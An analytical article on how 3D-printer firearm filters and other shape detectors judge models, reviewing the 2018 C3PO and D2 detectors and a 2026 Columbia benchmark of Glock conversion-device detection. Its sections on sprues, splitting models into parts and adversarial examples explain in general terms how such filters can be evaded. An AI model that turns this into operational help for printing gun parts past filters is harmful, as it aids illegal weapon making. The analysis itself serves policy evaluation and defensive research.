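# How changes of shape defeat content filters: evasion of 3D-model and image detectors, and the defences tried

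## How a filter judges shape, and why a changed shape can pass

A content filter is a program that checks files and blocks those with prohibited content. Many filters read text, but others judge shape or appearance. Services that host photographs compare uploads with known illegal images, some photocopiers block the copying of banknotes, and several American states want 3D printers that block the making of gun parts. New York enacted the first law on such printers in May 2026, and California's legislature was considering a similar bill in June, according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *In California and New York, a push to take aim at guns* (2026). Both measures direct experts to write standards for software that compares every design with a digital library of firearm parts and rejects similar designs.

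Such a filter relies on a detector, a program that scores each file and flags it when the score reaches a threshold. Evasion means changing a prohibited item so that the detector no longer flags it. The item must still work afterwards, so the evader needs a use-preserving transformation, a change that leaves the item usable, if necessary after some work by hand.

Solomon Diamond, an engineering professor at Dartmouth College, likened gun detection to a phone app that names a tree from a photograph. The comparison explains recognition but leaves out deliberate evasion. A detector that does well on unaltered objects may do badly on objects that someone has altered to evade it.

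### From model to printed part

Most 3D-printed objects begin in computer-aided design (CAD) software, which exports them as a mesh, a surface made of connected triangles. The usual file format, STL, records the corners of each triangle and very little else. *C3PO* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2018), a paper on recognising weapons inside a printer, describes how a program called a slicer reads the mesh, lets the user choose settings, cuts the model into thin layers and writes G-code, a list of movement instructions for the printer. The printer then lays down lines of melted plastic, layer by layer.

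A filter can work at any of these stages, and the data it checks differs at each. The crudest filters ignore shape and search file names and project descriptions for words such as "receiver". *Six levels of 3D printer security against 3D-printed guns*, a commentary in 3D Printing Journal, ranks this approach at level zero and calls it "ridiculous". *On the Generation and Mitigation of Harmful Geometry in Image-to-3D Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar filter on Cults, a website for sharing 3D models, which blocks searches for some gun brands but not others.

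A filter in the slicer can examine the complete model. Columbia University's *An Adversarial Benchmark for Firearm Detection in 3D Printing* describes the slicer as the easiest place to intervene and tests detectors there. The slicer also has information that the mesh lacks: which way up the user will print the object, how thick the walls will be, and often which material. 3D Printing Journal describes a hypothetical slicer that simulates whether the finished part could bear the loads of a firearm. Such a check would be slow and would also block many strong but lawful machine parts.

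G-code is harder to read as a shape because it describes the surface as a long series of nozzle movements. Li and colleagues recovered an outline by collecting the point where each movement starts and projecting those points onto three perpendicular planes, producing three flat pictures of the object. G-code also depends on how the object lies on the build plate. If the user turns the model before slicing, the layers cut it along different planes and nearly every coordinate changes. *One Video to Steal Them All* (2025), a study of design theft by filming printers at work, addressed this problem with a program that ignores rotation and shift when checking whether two G-code files describe the same object. A gun filter working from G-code needs to ignore them too.

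A camera inside the printer captures even less of the shape. In the second system that Li and colleagues propose, three cameras photograph the growing object every few layers, and the software's confidence rises as the shape emerges. The designer of such a filter therefore has to choose between stopping the print early, when there is hardly anything to recognise, and stopping it late, when the part is almost made.

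A filter can't detect cutting, filing, drilling or gluing done after the printer finishes the last layer. This matters a great deal for some of the changes described later.

A shape check can run on the printer itself or on a remote server. Michael Weinberg, a specialist in 3D-printing policy and a board member of the Open Source Hardware Association, says in 3D Printing Industry's *3D Printer Gun Screening Laws Tested by Technical and Enforcement Doubts* that most consumer printers lack the computing power to analyse shapes. A remote server has the power, but the printer then needs a constant connection and users must send their designs to the server. Weinberg adds that owners commonly modify the software of desktop printers and could disable a check that runs there. That would be tampering rather than evasion, since the detector would never score the file.

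### Matching and classifying

Detectors either compare a file with a list of known items or learn from examples what a category of items looks like. The second kind can classify files that aren't on any list.

The simplest form of matching uses a file hash, a short code computed from the exact bytes of a file. Two identical files have the same code, and a file with a single altered byte has a different one, so a hash finds exact copies and nothing else. To find copies that differ in their bytes, a detector needs a shape descriptor: a short list of numbers computed from the shape itself. Take a mug. Pick many thousands of pairs of points, spread evenly over its surface, measure the straight-line distance within each pair, and count how many distances fall between zero and one centimetre, between one and two, and so on. The counts form a descriptor. A second mug of the same design gives nearly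 the same counts, and a bracket gives others. If L is the library of prohibited items, the score of a new file x is its similarity to the closest entry:

s(x) = the largest value of similarity(x, k) over all k in L.

Julian Chultarsky of Physna, a company that sells geometric search, told the Associated Press that the method is "mature" and ready for this use. Finding similar shapes in a large collection is an established technique, but his assurance is little evidence that it works against people who alter their shapes on purpose. A matching detector also cannot flag a design that resembles nothing in its library.

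A classifier is trained on examples instead of checking objects against such a list. Its developers label examples of prohibited and permitted objects, and a training program adjusts the classifier until its scores separate the two groups. Some classifiers work on point clouds, which represent a shape by points sampled from its surface; others work on the mesh, or on pictures of the object from several sides. A good classifier will recognise a mug that was not in its training data. But its developers lose some control over which features it uses, since a network trained on a few hundred mugs may identify them by their handles.

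The two kinds overlap, because a trained network can also produce the descriptor that a matching system compares. A more useful distinction is whether the score measures likeness to an item on a list or membership in a category.

Neither score measures what an object is for. Weinberg's example is a gun component that looks much like part of a door hinge. The electronics company Adafruit, whose criticism of the printer bills appears in 3D Printing Industry's *Adafruit Warns of Flaws in the New Firearm Screening Bills*, lists pipes, brackets, wheelchair parts and prosthetics among the lawful objects that a filter might stop. 3D Printing Journal suggests that a network trained on enough models could recognise "design intent" in a distorted or divided model. It offers no evidence for this, and some objects, such as a length of tube, have no single intent to recognise.

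### What the error rates mean

A detector's false-positive rate is the share of permitted items that it flags, and its false-negative rate is the share of prohibited items that it misses. Lowering the detector's threshold catches more prohibited items but also flags more permitted ones.

Researchers often summarise this trade-off with one figure, the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen prohibited item scores higher than a randomly chosen permitted one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the detector does no better than chance. AUC covers all thresholds at once, so a printer owner cannot tell from it how often the threshold in use will block a permitted print job.

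The false-positive rate matters because prohibited items are rare. Suppose that users submit a million files and a hundred of them are prohibited. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the filter blocks about 10,000 lawful files to catch at most a hundred prohibited ones. At 0.01%, the Columbia benchmark's goal for deployment, it blocks about a hundred lawful files, and roughly half of its alarms are correct.

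Measured rates can be much worse than that when permitted and prohibited objects look alike. Liu and colleagues tested safeguards for software that turns a photograph into a 3D model. Their filters on the finished geometry reached F1 scores of 0.7 to 0.8, where F1 combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of harmful items caught, and 1 is perfect. Safeguards that caught more harmful shapes also flagged over 30% of the harmless objects that had been deliberately paired with similar-looking harmful ones. Combining several safeguards cut the share of harmful shapes that got through to under 1%, but it also flagged 11% of harmless items overall, a rate few printer owners would accept.

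### Evasion, stated formally

Write x for a prohibited item, s(x) for its score and t for the threshold. The detector flags x when s(x) ≥ t. The evader wants a transformation T that meets two conditions:

- s(T(x)) < t, so that the detector lets the changed item through;
- T(x) keeps the use of x, if necessary after some work by hand.

Let U(x) be the set of objects that serve the purpose of x in this sense, and let F be the set of objects that the detector flags. Evasion is possible in principle whenever some member of U(x) lies outside F, meaning that an object can be changed enough to go unflagged and still serve the same purpose.

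The defender therefore has to make F cover U(x), and can try to do so in two ways. Lowering t enlarges F in all directions, which brings in permitted objects along with prohibited ones. Building in invariance, the property of giving the same output before and after a given kind of change, is more selective. If s(T(x)) = s(x) for every rotation T, then no rotation can help the evader, whatever the threshold. But where U(x) includes objects that are also ordinary, such as the tube, no score computed from shape can flag all of U(x) without flagging ordinary objects too. The defender must then either miss some prohibited items or stop some permitted ones, however well the detector is engineered.

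Evasion also has a cost, which is central to the first formal treatment of the subject, *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004). The paper studied spam. Spammers had learned to fool filters by adding innocent words to their messages and breaking up suspicious words with stray punctuation. *Adversarial Classification* models this as a game between a classifier and an adversary who can change an item x into A(x) at a cost. Each feature of a message, such as the presence of a word, raises or lowers its score. The adversary looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the score below the threshold, which the paper calls the minimum cost camouflage, and makes those changes only if they cost less than a successful delivery is worth.

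In an invented example, a spammer's message scores 4.5 points above the filter's threshold. Respelling one suspicious word lowers the score by 3 points and takes 2 units of effort, while each innocent word added lowers it by 1 point and takes 1 unit. Adding five words would get the message through for 5 units of effort. Respelling the suspicious word and adding two innocent ones would also get it through, for only 4 units, so the spammer does that if delivery is worth more than 4 units of effort.

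This model already requires the altered item to remain useful. Dalvi and colleagues note that a spammer will not change a message so much that it no longer helps to sell the product. Their model assumes that each side knows the other's costs and methods, which they concede is unlikely in practice. But their main criticism of standard data mining, that it assumes the data would be the same whether or not anyone was classifying it, also applies to shape filters. Once a filter is in use, the items that arrive depend on it, so an error rate measured on unaltered items no longer predicts the filter's error rate in use.

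### The families of change

The transformations that matter for shape fall into eight families. A mug and a wall bracket are enough to illustrate them.

| Family | Example | Property of the detector that it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Change of pose | The mug lies on its side or stands elsewhere on the build plate | Invariance to rotation and shift |
| Re-encoding | The same surface, built from different triangles or stored in another order | Whether the score depends on the surface or on the file |
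| Surface noise | The mug has a slightly rough skin | Stability under small changes |
| Bending | The bracket's arm leans a little further out | Tolerance of altered proportions |
| Added material | A block fills the gap between the mug and its handle | Recognition of an item inside a larger shape |
| Removed or unfinished material | The bracket has no screw holes yet | Recognition from incomplete evidence |
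| Division | The mug and its handle are separate files | Recognition of fragments, and memory from one file to the next |
| Merging | The mug is part of a model of a laid table | Separation of one object from its surroundings |

Changing a model's pose or re-encoding its file leaves the object unchanged, so a detector can ignore these differences without flagging any more permitted objects. The distance counts described earlier do this. Turning a mug does not alter the distance between two points on it, and if the points are spread evenly over the surface, it hardly matters which triangles they fall on. A file hash changes in both cases, but this defect has a known repair and does not show that shape detection in general is hopeless. Weinberg's observation that a minor alteration changes a file's digital signature is correct about hashes but much weaker as an objection to descriptors.

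Whether an object still works after noise or bending depends on how much its shape has changed. If a bracket's screw hole moves by half a millimetre, the screw may still go in, but if it moves by five, the bracket is useless. The acceptable amount of change depends on what the object is for, which the mesh does not record. A general measure of geometric difference is a poor substitute for that information, because a small change in geometry can have a large effect on function. *SAMS* (2026), which looks at sabotage of STL files rather than at evasion, warns that shifted corner points in a model can pass for noise even when the alteration is significant.

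The remaining families change what the file contains, so the defender has to decide what still counts as the item. A bracket without its holes is still plainly a bracket, but as more detail is removed it becomes an L-shaped piece of plastic and then a block. The filter needs a cutoff somewhere in that sequence, because otherwise it will flag blocks too.

### Why sprues and splits are different

In casting and in model kits, a sprue is surplus material attached to a part and removed afterwards. The word can also describe any material that someone adds to a printed object intending to remove it later. In a split, the user divides one object into parts, submits them separately and joins them later. Most research on evasion has studied other kinds of change because of how that research began.

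The next large step after the work on spam came in 2013. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of the field, Biggio and colleagues and Szegedy and colleagues independently found an effective way to construct evasions against trained models, including neural networks. They treated the task as an optimisation problem, using the model's own mathematics to find the small change that moves the score most. Szegedy and colleagues called the results adversarial examples. NIST defines an adversarial example broadly, as a modified sample that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave, and an evasion attack is an attempt to produce one.

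That definition does not require the change to be small, but much of the research keeps it small because its standard case is a photograph that a person still recognises and a program does not. Researchers usually require T(x) to differ from x by at most a small amount ε, measured over all pixels or all surface points. Within that limit, they can compare attacks, train against them and sometimes prove that none exists.

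The limit has no purpose for a sprue, because nobody needs to recognise the mug until someone has cut the block away. If R stands for that handwork, R(T(x)) only has to be about as useful as x, and T(x) can differ from x by as much as the evader's plastic and labour allow. 3D Printing Journal notes informally that a user could add solids to a model and remove them by hand, "much like supports", the temporary props that many prints need anyway. Because legitimate prints so often include removable material, a filter cannot treat it as suspicious in itself.

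A defender can score regions of a model instead of the whole, so that the detector still recognises a mug with a block attached. This should help, but each region adds another chance of a false alarm. If the detector wrongly flags one region in 10,000, and a typical model has 100 regions whose errors are independent, it will wrongly flag about 1% of all models. That is about 10,000 false alarms per million files, compared with 100 in the earlier example.

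Splitting an object creates a different problem, because the detector may never receive the whole object. It receives x₁, then x₂, perhaps days apart, and each can score below t even if the joined object would score well above it. People routinely divide large models to fit them on a small build plate, so division is no more suspicious than supports are. To recognise the whole, a filter would have to either flag fragments or keep a record of past jobs and test how the pieces fit together. Fragments look more generic than complete objects, so flagging them would cause more false positives. With a record, a thousand stored pieces would make 499,500 possible pairs, and checking for objects in three parts would add more combinations. The record would also be a permanent file on what a person makes at home, which goes well beyond what most supporters of printer filters have asked for.

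### Training and testing against evasion

The best-known defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training. During training, developers repeatedly generate evasive versions of the examples, label them correctly and add them to the training data. Vassilev and colleagues count it among the three most promising defences, but note that it takes a lot of computation and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary items. For shape filters, its usefulness depends on the kind of change. A program can generate unlimited turned, roughened and slightly bent mugs, and check that each is still a mug. There is no comparable way to generate everything a person might attach to a mug and later saw off, so developers have to guess which examples to include and hope that the detector generalises from them.

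Another defence is a robustness certificate, a proof that a detector's output stays the same under a stated set of changes to the input. The main method for obtaining one at scale is randomized smoothing, in which the system adds random noise to the input many times and returns the most common answer. That answer is provably the same for every input within a certain distance of the original, but adding a sprue of any size changes the shape by much more than that distance.

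The value of testing a defence depends on what the attacker knows. NIST's taxonomy separates white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker can do little more than submit items and observe the result. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers have repeatedly published defences after testing them against weak attacks, and that stronger attacks have then broken them. Tramèr and colleagues designed adaptive attacks against 13 published defences and got past all 13. A fixed list of disguises is an easier test than an adaptive attack, because the people who drew up the list were not trying to beat the detector.

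Real attackers may not need such elaborate methods. The NIST taxonomy describes a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of a commercial detector for phishing pages, the fake websites that collect passwords. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector's image classifier had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images rather than using optimisation.

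## The first gun detectors for 3D printers, 2013 to 2018

In June 2013 Create it REAL, a Danish company that sells components and software to makers of 3D printers, announced a program to stop printers from making guns. It was responding to the Liberator, a printable gun whose blueprints the Texas group Defense Distributed had offered on its website until the US State Department ordered it to take them down. In The Copenhagen Post's *Danish company blocks handgun printing* (2013), Jeremie Pierre Gay, its chief executive, said that nobody knew who would be responsible when a printed gun hurt someone, so printer manufacturers could protect themselves by installing a block. He said the block would also let parents buy a printer without worrying about what their children might do with it.

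Stevenson (2013), in *Preventing 3D Gun Printing?*, quoted the company's description of its method. When a user opened a file, the software compared the model's characteristics with a list of firearm characteristics and refused to display or print the model if certain features matched. For safety, the user's computer held the list but no gun models. According to Big Think's *Danish Company Creates 3D Printer Gun-Blocking Software*, Gay said that it "works like an antivirus", backed by a central database of firearm files. Fox News, citing the press release, reported that the software looked for components rather than the designs of particular guns. The software was therefore a matching detector that used a list of characteristics as its shape descriptor.

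The comparison with antivirus software suggests a weakness, because antivirus lists need constant updating as people alter malware to escape them. Stevenson expected determined designers to make models that would get past the check, and thought printer owners might end up subscribing to a detection service. 3D Printing Industry also predicted that people would modify gun parts to evade the program, or crack the software.

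The company planned to license the program to printer makers for several thousand euros a year, according to Reason's *Danish Company Says Its Software Will Block 3D-Printing of Guns*. When it was announced, the program ran only on Create it REAL's own hardware and was not yet on sale. Stevenson did not know how well it worked. The announcement shows that the idea existed in 2013, but not how well the program performed.

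### C3PO and its 22 models

Measured results came in 2018 with C3PO, a system by Li and colleagues that turns G-code into flat pictures of the object. They needed thousands of pictures to train a classifier but had only 22 3D models to make them from, which they sorted into ten classes. Six classes had three models each: pistols, revolvers, "special revolvers", gun parts, toy guns and gun-like objects. The other four had one each: a cup, a horse, a Father's Day trophy and a "portal gun". The pistols included a prop Beretta, so the network was learning to recognise what a gun looks like, whether or not the object could fire.

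To get more images, the team set each model at six angles about each of three axes, in steps of 15°, which gave 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 poses. They then rotated and mirrored the images to cover the remaining directions, for a total of 62,200. A convolutional neural network, then the standard image classifier, put 92.1% of the test images in the right class from a single view and 93.6% from three views combined.

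Several choices made these figures look better than they otherwise would. For the single-view set, people voted on which of an object's three projections they could recognise, and the team discarded the other two. A printer would have no people to choose the view. The three-view set avoids this problem because it keeps all the projections. For both sets, the published figure is the best result from five network settings, which scored 89.5% to 92.1% on single views and 90.9% to 93.6% on three.

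How the team divided the images has a larger effect. They drew five images in six at random from each class for training and tested on the rest, so pictures of the same 22 models appear in both sets. The data for the camera version consist of 4,752 image sequences, or 216 poses for each model. On average, a random split leaves 180 poses of each model for training and 36 for testing. Even a pose at the corner of the grid has three neighbours that differ from it by a single 15° turn. The chance that all three fell into the test set is (1/6)³, or about one in 200, so for more than 99% of the test poses, the network had already trained on the same object turned by 15°.

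The test therefore measures whether the network can recognise a familiar object in a slightly unfamiliar pose. It provides almost no evidence about how the network would handle a pistol that was not among the 22 models, and recognising unlisted designs is the main reason to use a classifier instead of a list. A better test would hold back whole models, for example by training the network on two of the pistols and testing it on the third. Li and colleagues report no such test, and four of their classes could not be tested this way because each contains only one model.

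Accuracy over ten classes is also a poor guide to how a filter would behave, because it counts every misclassification equally. Mistaking a revolver for a pistol lowers accuracy as much as mistaking a pistol for a toy, but only the second error would let a gun through the filter. The paper gives no false-positive rate.

The same team had earlier published a set of smaller pictures, made from 30 models. *Image Dataset for Visual Objects Classification in 3D Printing* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2018) reports 98.16% accuracy on it. The team had removed by hand every picture that was mostly blank or that a person could not recognise, but a working filter would have to judge those views too.

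C3PO's camera version did worse. The team simulated the cameras by drawing the growing object from its G-code after every five layers. A recurrent network, which carries information forward from one image to the next, processed the images in order and output a class once its running confidence passed a set threshold. At the lowest threshold, it used about 19 images and was right 14.6% of the time, hardly better than guessing among ten classes. At the highest, it was right 78.4% of the time but needed 71 images on average. An average print produced only about 100 images, so the printer would already have made most of the object. This experiment also used a random split, so accuracy on an unfamiliar gun could well be lower.

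### Distances between random points

Pham, Lee and colleagues worked directly from the mesh in *Anti-3D Weapon Model Detection for Safe 3D Printing* (2018). They trained a neural network on a descriptor called D2, the count of distances illustrated earlier with a mug, to catch designs that were not in any library. Osada, Funkhouser and colleagues had introduced D2 in *Shape Distributions* (2002) for searching collections of 3D models.

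Pham and colleagues use 1,024 × 1,024 random pairs of points, a little over a million. They divide the range from the shortest distance to the longest into 1,024 equal bins and record the share of pairs that falls into each. The network receives only these 1,024 numbers.

A line of algebra shows why D2 survives rotation. Suppose that a user turns an object by a rotation R and shifts it by t. A point p moves to Rp + t and a point q to Rq + t, and the distance between them becomes

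|(Rp + t) − (Rq + t)| = |R(p − q)| = |p − q|.

Shifting or rotating a model does not change the distances between its points, so D2 is unaffected by rotation at any angle, whereas C3PO's network had to learn about rotation from examples. The only remaining variation is sampling noise. A million pairs in 1,024 bins average about 1,000 per bin, so two runs on the same mug will typically differ by a few percent in each bin. Mirroring also preserves distances, so D2 cannot distinguish a left-hand glove from a right-hand one.

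Getting the same result when a file divides the same shape into different triangles takes more care. Osada and colleagues choose triangles with probability proportional to their area, then pick a random point inside each, which spreads the points evenly over the surface. They warn that sampling the triangles' corners would make the result depend on how the file divides the surface. Pham and colleagues include the corners among their candidate points and do not mention weighting by area, so their method may be less stable when the triangles change.

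Osada and colleagues tested D2 on ten models and eight altered copies of each. The alterations included rotation, mirroring, slight stretching, 1% random noise, and the deletion or duplication of 5% of the polygons. All 90 models resembled other versions of the same object more than anything else. A harder test used 133 models in 25 classes, which a third party had grouped more by function than by shape. The closest match came from the right class only 66% of the time. The boats did badly because their uses were more alike than their shapes.

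### From 42.5% to 98%

Pham and colleagues gathered five collections of 3D models from websites such as Thingiverse, trained their network on them, and tested it on a fifth of each collection. The main results are the averages in the last column.

| Models in collection | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55.00% | 30.00% | 42.50% |
| 600 | 62.50% | 62.50% | 62.50% |
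| 1,000 | 76.75% | 80.50% | 78.62% |
| 2,000 | 94.94% | 99.64% | 97.29% |
| 4,000 | 96.35% | 99.72% | 98.03% |

These averages combine accuracy on the training models with accuracy on the test models, which is odd because only test accuracy measures performance on new files. In the first row, the network got six of the 20 test models right, while random guessing between the two possible answers would get ten on average. The last two test figures do not correspond to a whole number of correct answers among 400 or 800 models, so they may be averages over several runs.

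It is also unclear what the network's two outputs represent. A table in the paper lists the test classes as firearm and knife. If those are the outputs, the network learned to tell guns from knives, and the 98% figure does not measure how often it would stop a harmless print. If the outputs are weapon and non-weapon, the false-positive rate is still missing. A random split could inflate the result here too, because sharing sites often hold several revised copies of one design, and the paper does not describe any check for near-duplicates.

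Pham and colleagues compare their 98.03% with the 66% that Osada and colleagues reported and conclude that training a network beats matching. The comparison is weak because Osada and colleagues had 25 classes and 133 models in all, while the later system had two classes and 4,000 models. More data probably helped, as the table suggests, but nobody ran the two methods on the same task.

### What additions and cuts do to D2

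Rotating a model does not change the distance between any two points on its surface, but adding material reduces the share of random pairs that lie entirely on the original shape. For example, if a block adds 60 cm² to a wall bracket with a surface of 140 cm², ignoring the small area where they touch, the block makes up a = 60/200 = 0.3 of the new surface. A random point lies on the bracket with probability 1 − a, so both points of a pair lie on it with probability (1 − a)² = 0.7² = 49%. One point lies on the bracket and one on the block in 2a(1 − a) = 42% of pairs, and both lie on the block in the remaining a² = 9%.

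If h is the bracket's histogram of distances, g the block's, and c the histogram of distances from one to the other, the combined object has the histogram

h′ = (1 − a)²h + 2a(1 − a)c + a²g.

A block that supplies less than a third of the surface thus replaces just over half of the measurements. The detector may still work, because some of the new distances will fall into the same bins as the old ones, and the remaining difference may be too small to change the network's output. If the bins stay fixed, the histogram can change by at most 51%. But Pham and colleagues set their bins by the object's longest distance, so an addition that makes the object longer also moves the bins. Osada and colleagues had already found that scaling by the longest distance gave 63% accuracy in their tests, against 66% for scaling by the average, because the longest distance is less stable.

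The formula also explains why D2 did so well in the robustness tests. At a = 0.05, about 90% of pairs still lie on the original object. Osada and colleagues correctly expected a small change in the model to cause a small change in the histogram, but a sprue can be large, and a large one changes the histogram more.

Dividing a model removes pairs of points instead of diluting them. If someone cuts the bracket into two pieces with equal surface areas, a quarter of the original pairs have both points on the first piece and another quarter have both on the second. The other half have one point on each piece, so those pairs now appear in neither file. The detector still samples a million pairs from each piece, but it draws them from only a quarter of the original pairs, plus any pairs that include surface exposed by the cut. With k equal pieces, each keeps 1/k² of the original pairs, or a sixteenth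 for four pieces.

The missing distances may be the ones that made the object recognisable. Osada and colleagues plotted D2 for two separate spheres and found two humps, one from distances within each sphere and one from distances between them. Lamps in their collection had a similar two-humped histogram, with the base and the shade in place of the spheres. Cutting such a lamp through its stem removes the second hump and leaves each half with a histogram much closer to that of a ball. Lowering a filter's threshold to catch half-lamps would make it start to flag balls.

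Tangelder and Veltkamp note in *A Survey of Content Based 3D Shape Retrieval Methods* that this whole family of descriptors does not support partial matching, the recognition of one shape inside another. A single histogram for the whole object does not record which part a distance came from. They add that such descriptors separate broad categories well but often fail on objects with the same overall form and different details, which is a problem for a filter that must distinguish a gun component from a hinge. Descriptors of the surface around many separate points allow partial matching but take longer to compare. Neither of the 2018 weapon detectors used these local descriptors.

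Neither team tested deliberate evasion, such as attaching something to a model or dividing it. Li and colleagues varied the pose because ordinary users lay objects down in different ways. Pham and colleagues use the word "attacks" for rotation, scaling, shifting and noise, and they base their claim that D2 resists these on earlier experiments with harmless objects. They also left gun components to future work, and Columbia's benchmark covered them in 2026.

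## A 2026 test of detectors for known gun parts

*An Adversarial Benchmark for Firearm Detection in 3D Printing*, by a team at Columbia University, covers gun components and deliberate disguise, which the 2018 papers had left out. It is on the website of the Geometry and the City Lab, a new academic group for geometry processing, the branch of computing that handles 3D shapes. Silvia Sellán, an assistant professor of computer science, directs the lab, according to her home page, *Silvia Sellán*. The benchmark lists no authors or date, but it was online by the end of August 2026. The team calls it a public code repository but gives no link to any code, so outsiders have only a short summary of the methods.

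The team wrote for non-technical officials and institutions deciding whether to require gun-blocking software, and told them that "the technology is there". Others had argued the opposite. Weinberg (2026), in *3d printer gun screen*, called both hash matching and geometry matching "incredibly fragile", because a small change that left a part working would stop it matching the list. Bill Decker, executive chairman of the Association of 3D Printing, supports the New York and California measures, but said in WTOP News' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026) that "it's not going to work". The dispute could affect New York's mandate, which the state can delay if its study group finds the technology not yet feasible.

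### 28 designs and their disguises

All the prohibited items in the test are conversion devices for Glock pistols, small parts that make a semi-automatic handgun fire automatically. The team keeps its 28 designs private. The permitted items are mechanical parts from CAD software and scans of everyday objects. The team assumed that the detector receives the complete 3D model, as it would in a slicer, and that it only has to recognise designs already in its catalogue.

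Simulated adversaries then altered the files while keeping them printable. They rotated and shifted the models, added slight random noise to the surface, rebuilt the surface from new triangles, and reordered the data in the file. They also appended invalid geometry that could crash a carelessly written checker. This last change tests how the software handles errors more than how well it recognises shapes, and the filter's designer must decide whether a file that crashes the check should print.

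The result was about 9,200 prohibited shapes (roughly 330 versions of each design) and 4,400 permitted ones. The team set aside about 4,000 of the prohibited shapes and 1,000 of the permitted ones for the final test and used the rest for training.

The simplest of the four detectors is a file hash, which the team calls the "industry status quo". The other three examine the shape itself.

### The overtones of a surface

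The most accurate detector uses what the team calls a geometric signature and compares to the overtones of a bell. A drum is easier to picture. When someone strikes a drum, the skin vibrates in a set of fixed patterns, each with its own pitch, and the size and outline of the skin determine the pitches. If φ is the height of one such pattern at each point, the possible patterns are the solutions of

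−Δφ = λφ, with φ = 0 at the rim.

The Laplacian, Δ, measures how the average height just around a point differs from the height at the point itself. In a solution, tension pulls every point back in proportion to its height, so the whole pattern rises and falls in step. The eigenvalue λ is proportional to the square of the frequency.

The Laplace–Beltrami operator is the same measure on a curved surface, such as the outside of a mug. A closed surface has no edge, so the equation needs no edge condition. It has solutions only for a particular list of values, λ₀ = 0, λ₁, λ₂ and so on, called the spectrum. For a sphere of radius r, the spectrum begins with 0, then 2/r² three times, then 6/r² five times. The first few dozen values can serve as a shape descriptor.

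Any solution on a closed surface S satisfies

λ = ∫|∇φ|² dA / ∫φ² dA, with both integrals taken over all of S.

The top integral adds up the squared slope of the pattern over the surface, and the bottom one adds up its squared height. The pattern moves with the mug when it is turned or shifted, so slopes along the surface, heights and areas stay the same. Neither integral changes, so λ doesn't either. Rotation therefore leaves the signature unchanged for the same kind of reason that it leaves D2, the distance count used in 2018, unchanged, although the signature depends on geometry along the surface instead of straight lines through space.

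A computer has only triangles to work with, so programs usually solve an approximate version, Kφ = λMφ, where φ lists heights at the triangles' corners and the matrices K and M come from the triangles' angles and areas. Reordering the file only renumbers the rows and columns, so the eigenvalues don't change. Rebuilding the surface from new triangles gives different matrices, but they approximate the same two integrals, so the eigenvalues are nearly equal if the triangles are small enough. The low eigenvalues agree best because their patterns vary slowly and extend over many triangles. Slight noise also affects them least.

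Doubling the size of a mug leaves its patterns the same but divides every λ by four, as the formula for the sphere shows. The team lists rescaling among the changes that its signature ignores, so the detector presumably corrects for size, perhaps by multiplying each λ by the surface area. Ignoring size removes one way of telling a conversion device from a larger harmless part, since a device at twice its proper size would not fit the pistol.

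The spectrum does not completely determine a shape. In 1992 mathematicians constructed two flat drums with different outlines and identical overtones, but a filter is unlikely to encounter such a pair by chance. A more common problem is that bending a surface without stretching it leaves the spectrum unchanged. A sheet of paper, for example, has the same spectrum lying flat as it does curled into an open tube.

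Both integrals cover the whole surface, so no eigenvalue belongs to any one part of it, and this property is important for evasion. For example, a guitar string of length L has the eigenvalues (nπ/L)² for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. When a player presses the string at its midpoint, L halves and every eigenvalue becomes four times as large. All the overtones rise by an octave, although the half that still vibrates has not changed.

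Surfaces behave similarly when someone adds to them or cuts them. By Weyl's law, the kth eigenvalue of a surface with area A is about 4πk/A when k is large. If adding a block to the 140 cm² bracket increases its surface to 200 cm², the high eigenvalues fall to about 70% of their old values. Correcting for size cancels that general drop, but the low eigenvalues also change in a way that depends on the combined shape, and no number in the list then describes the bracket alone. A slight addition usually changes the low eigenvalues only slightly, so a detector with a loose threshold may still recognise the bracket.

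### Points and pictures

The two remaining detectors are neural networks. One is PointNet, which Charles Qi, Hao Su and colleagues published in 2017, as the list of papers at Princeton ModelNet records. It reads a point cloud. A small network h converts the coordinates of each point into a long list of numbers, using the same rule for every point. For each place in the list, the program keeps only the largest value that any point produced, and a second network g turns those maxima into a score:

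s(x) = g(max over i of h(pᵢ)).

The order of the points does not affect the score, because the largest of a set of numbers is the same in any order. Rotating the shape does change the coordinates, and the formula does not correct for this, so the team had to train PointNet with examples to ignore orientation. Because PointNet keeps only the maxima, a fairly small number of points determines the score, which has made PointNet a standard target for attacks on shape classifiers.

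The other network works from pictures. A program renders the object from many camera angles, a network of the type used for ordinary photographs processes each picture, and a final step combines the results into one decision. C3PO's approach is similar, but it uses three projections of nozzle movements instead of many views of a complete surface. The rendered pictures show only what is visible from outside, whereas PointNet's points can also lie on internal surfaces.

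### The results

The team reports an AUC for each detector. Pairing each of the roughly 4,000 prohibited shapes with each of the 1,000 permitted ones gives about four million pairs, and a detector's AUC shows in how many of them it scored the permitted shape higher.

| Detector | AUC | Wrongly ordered pairs, of 4 million | Time per file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric signature | 1.0000 | about 8 | 107 ms |
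| Multi-view image network | 0.9989 | about 4,400 | 119 ms |
| PointNet | 0.9938 | about 24,800 | 46 ms |
| File hash | 0.50 | about 2 million, counting each tie as half | 1 ms |

Hashing's score of 0.50 comes from ties, because a hash gives almost every altered device the same score as a harmless file. The test consists almost entirely of altered copies, so the result had to be close to 0.50 and is less informative than it looks. The team likens it to a coin flip, but a hash doesn't flag files at random.

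Rotating a model, roughening it slightly or rebuilding its mesh did not defeat the other three detectors, which contradicts part of Weinberg's claim. The team reports that no single kind of change brought any of the three below about 99% accuracy, but does not report how they performed against several kinds at once.

At the threshold the team chose, the geometric signature raised no false alarms on the 1,000 permitted files and missed two of the roughly 4,000 devices. The team does not say when it chose that threshold. If it did so after seeing the test scores, the absence of false alarms is weak evidence of accuracy, because anyone can set a threshold just above the highest-scoring permitted file. Missing only two devices would still be impressive, because all the others scored above every permitted file.

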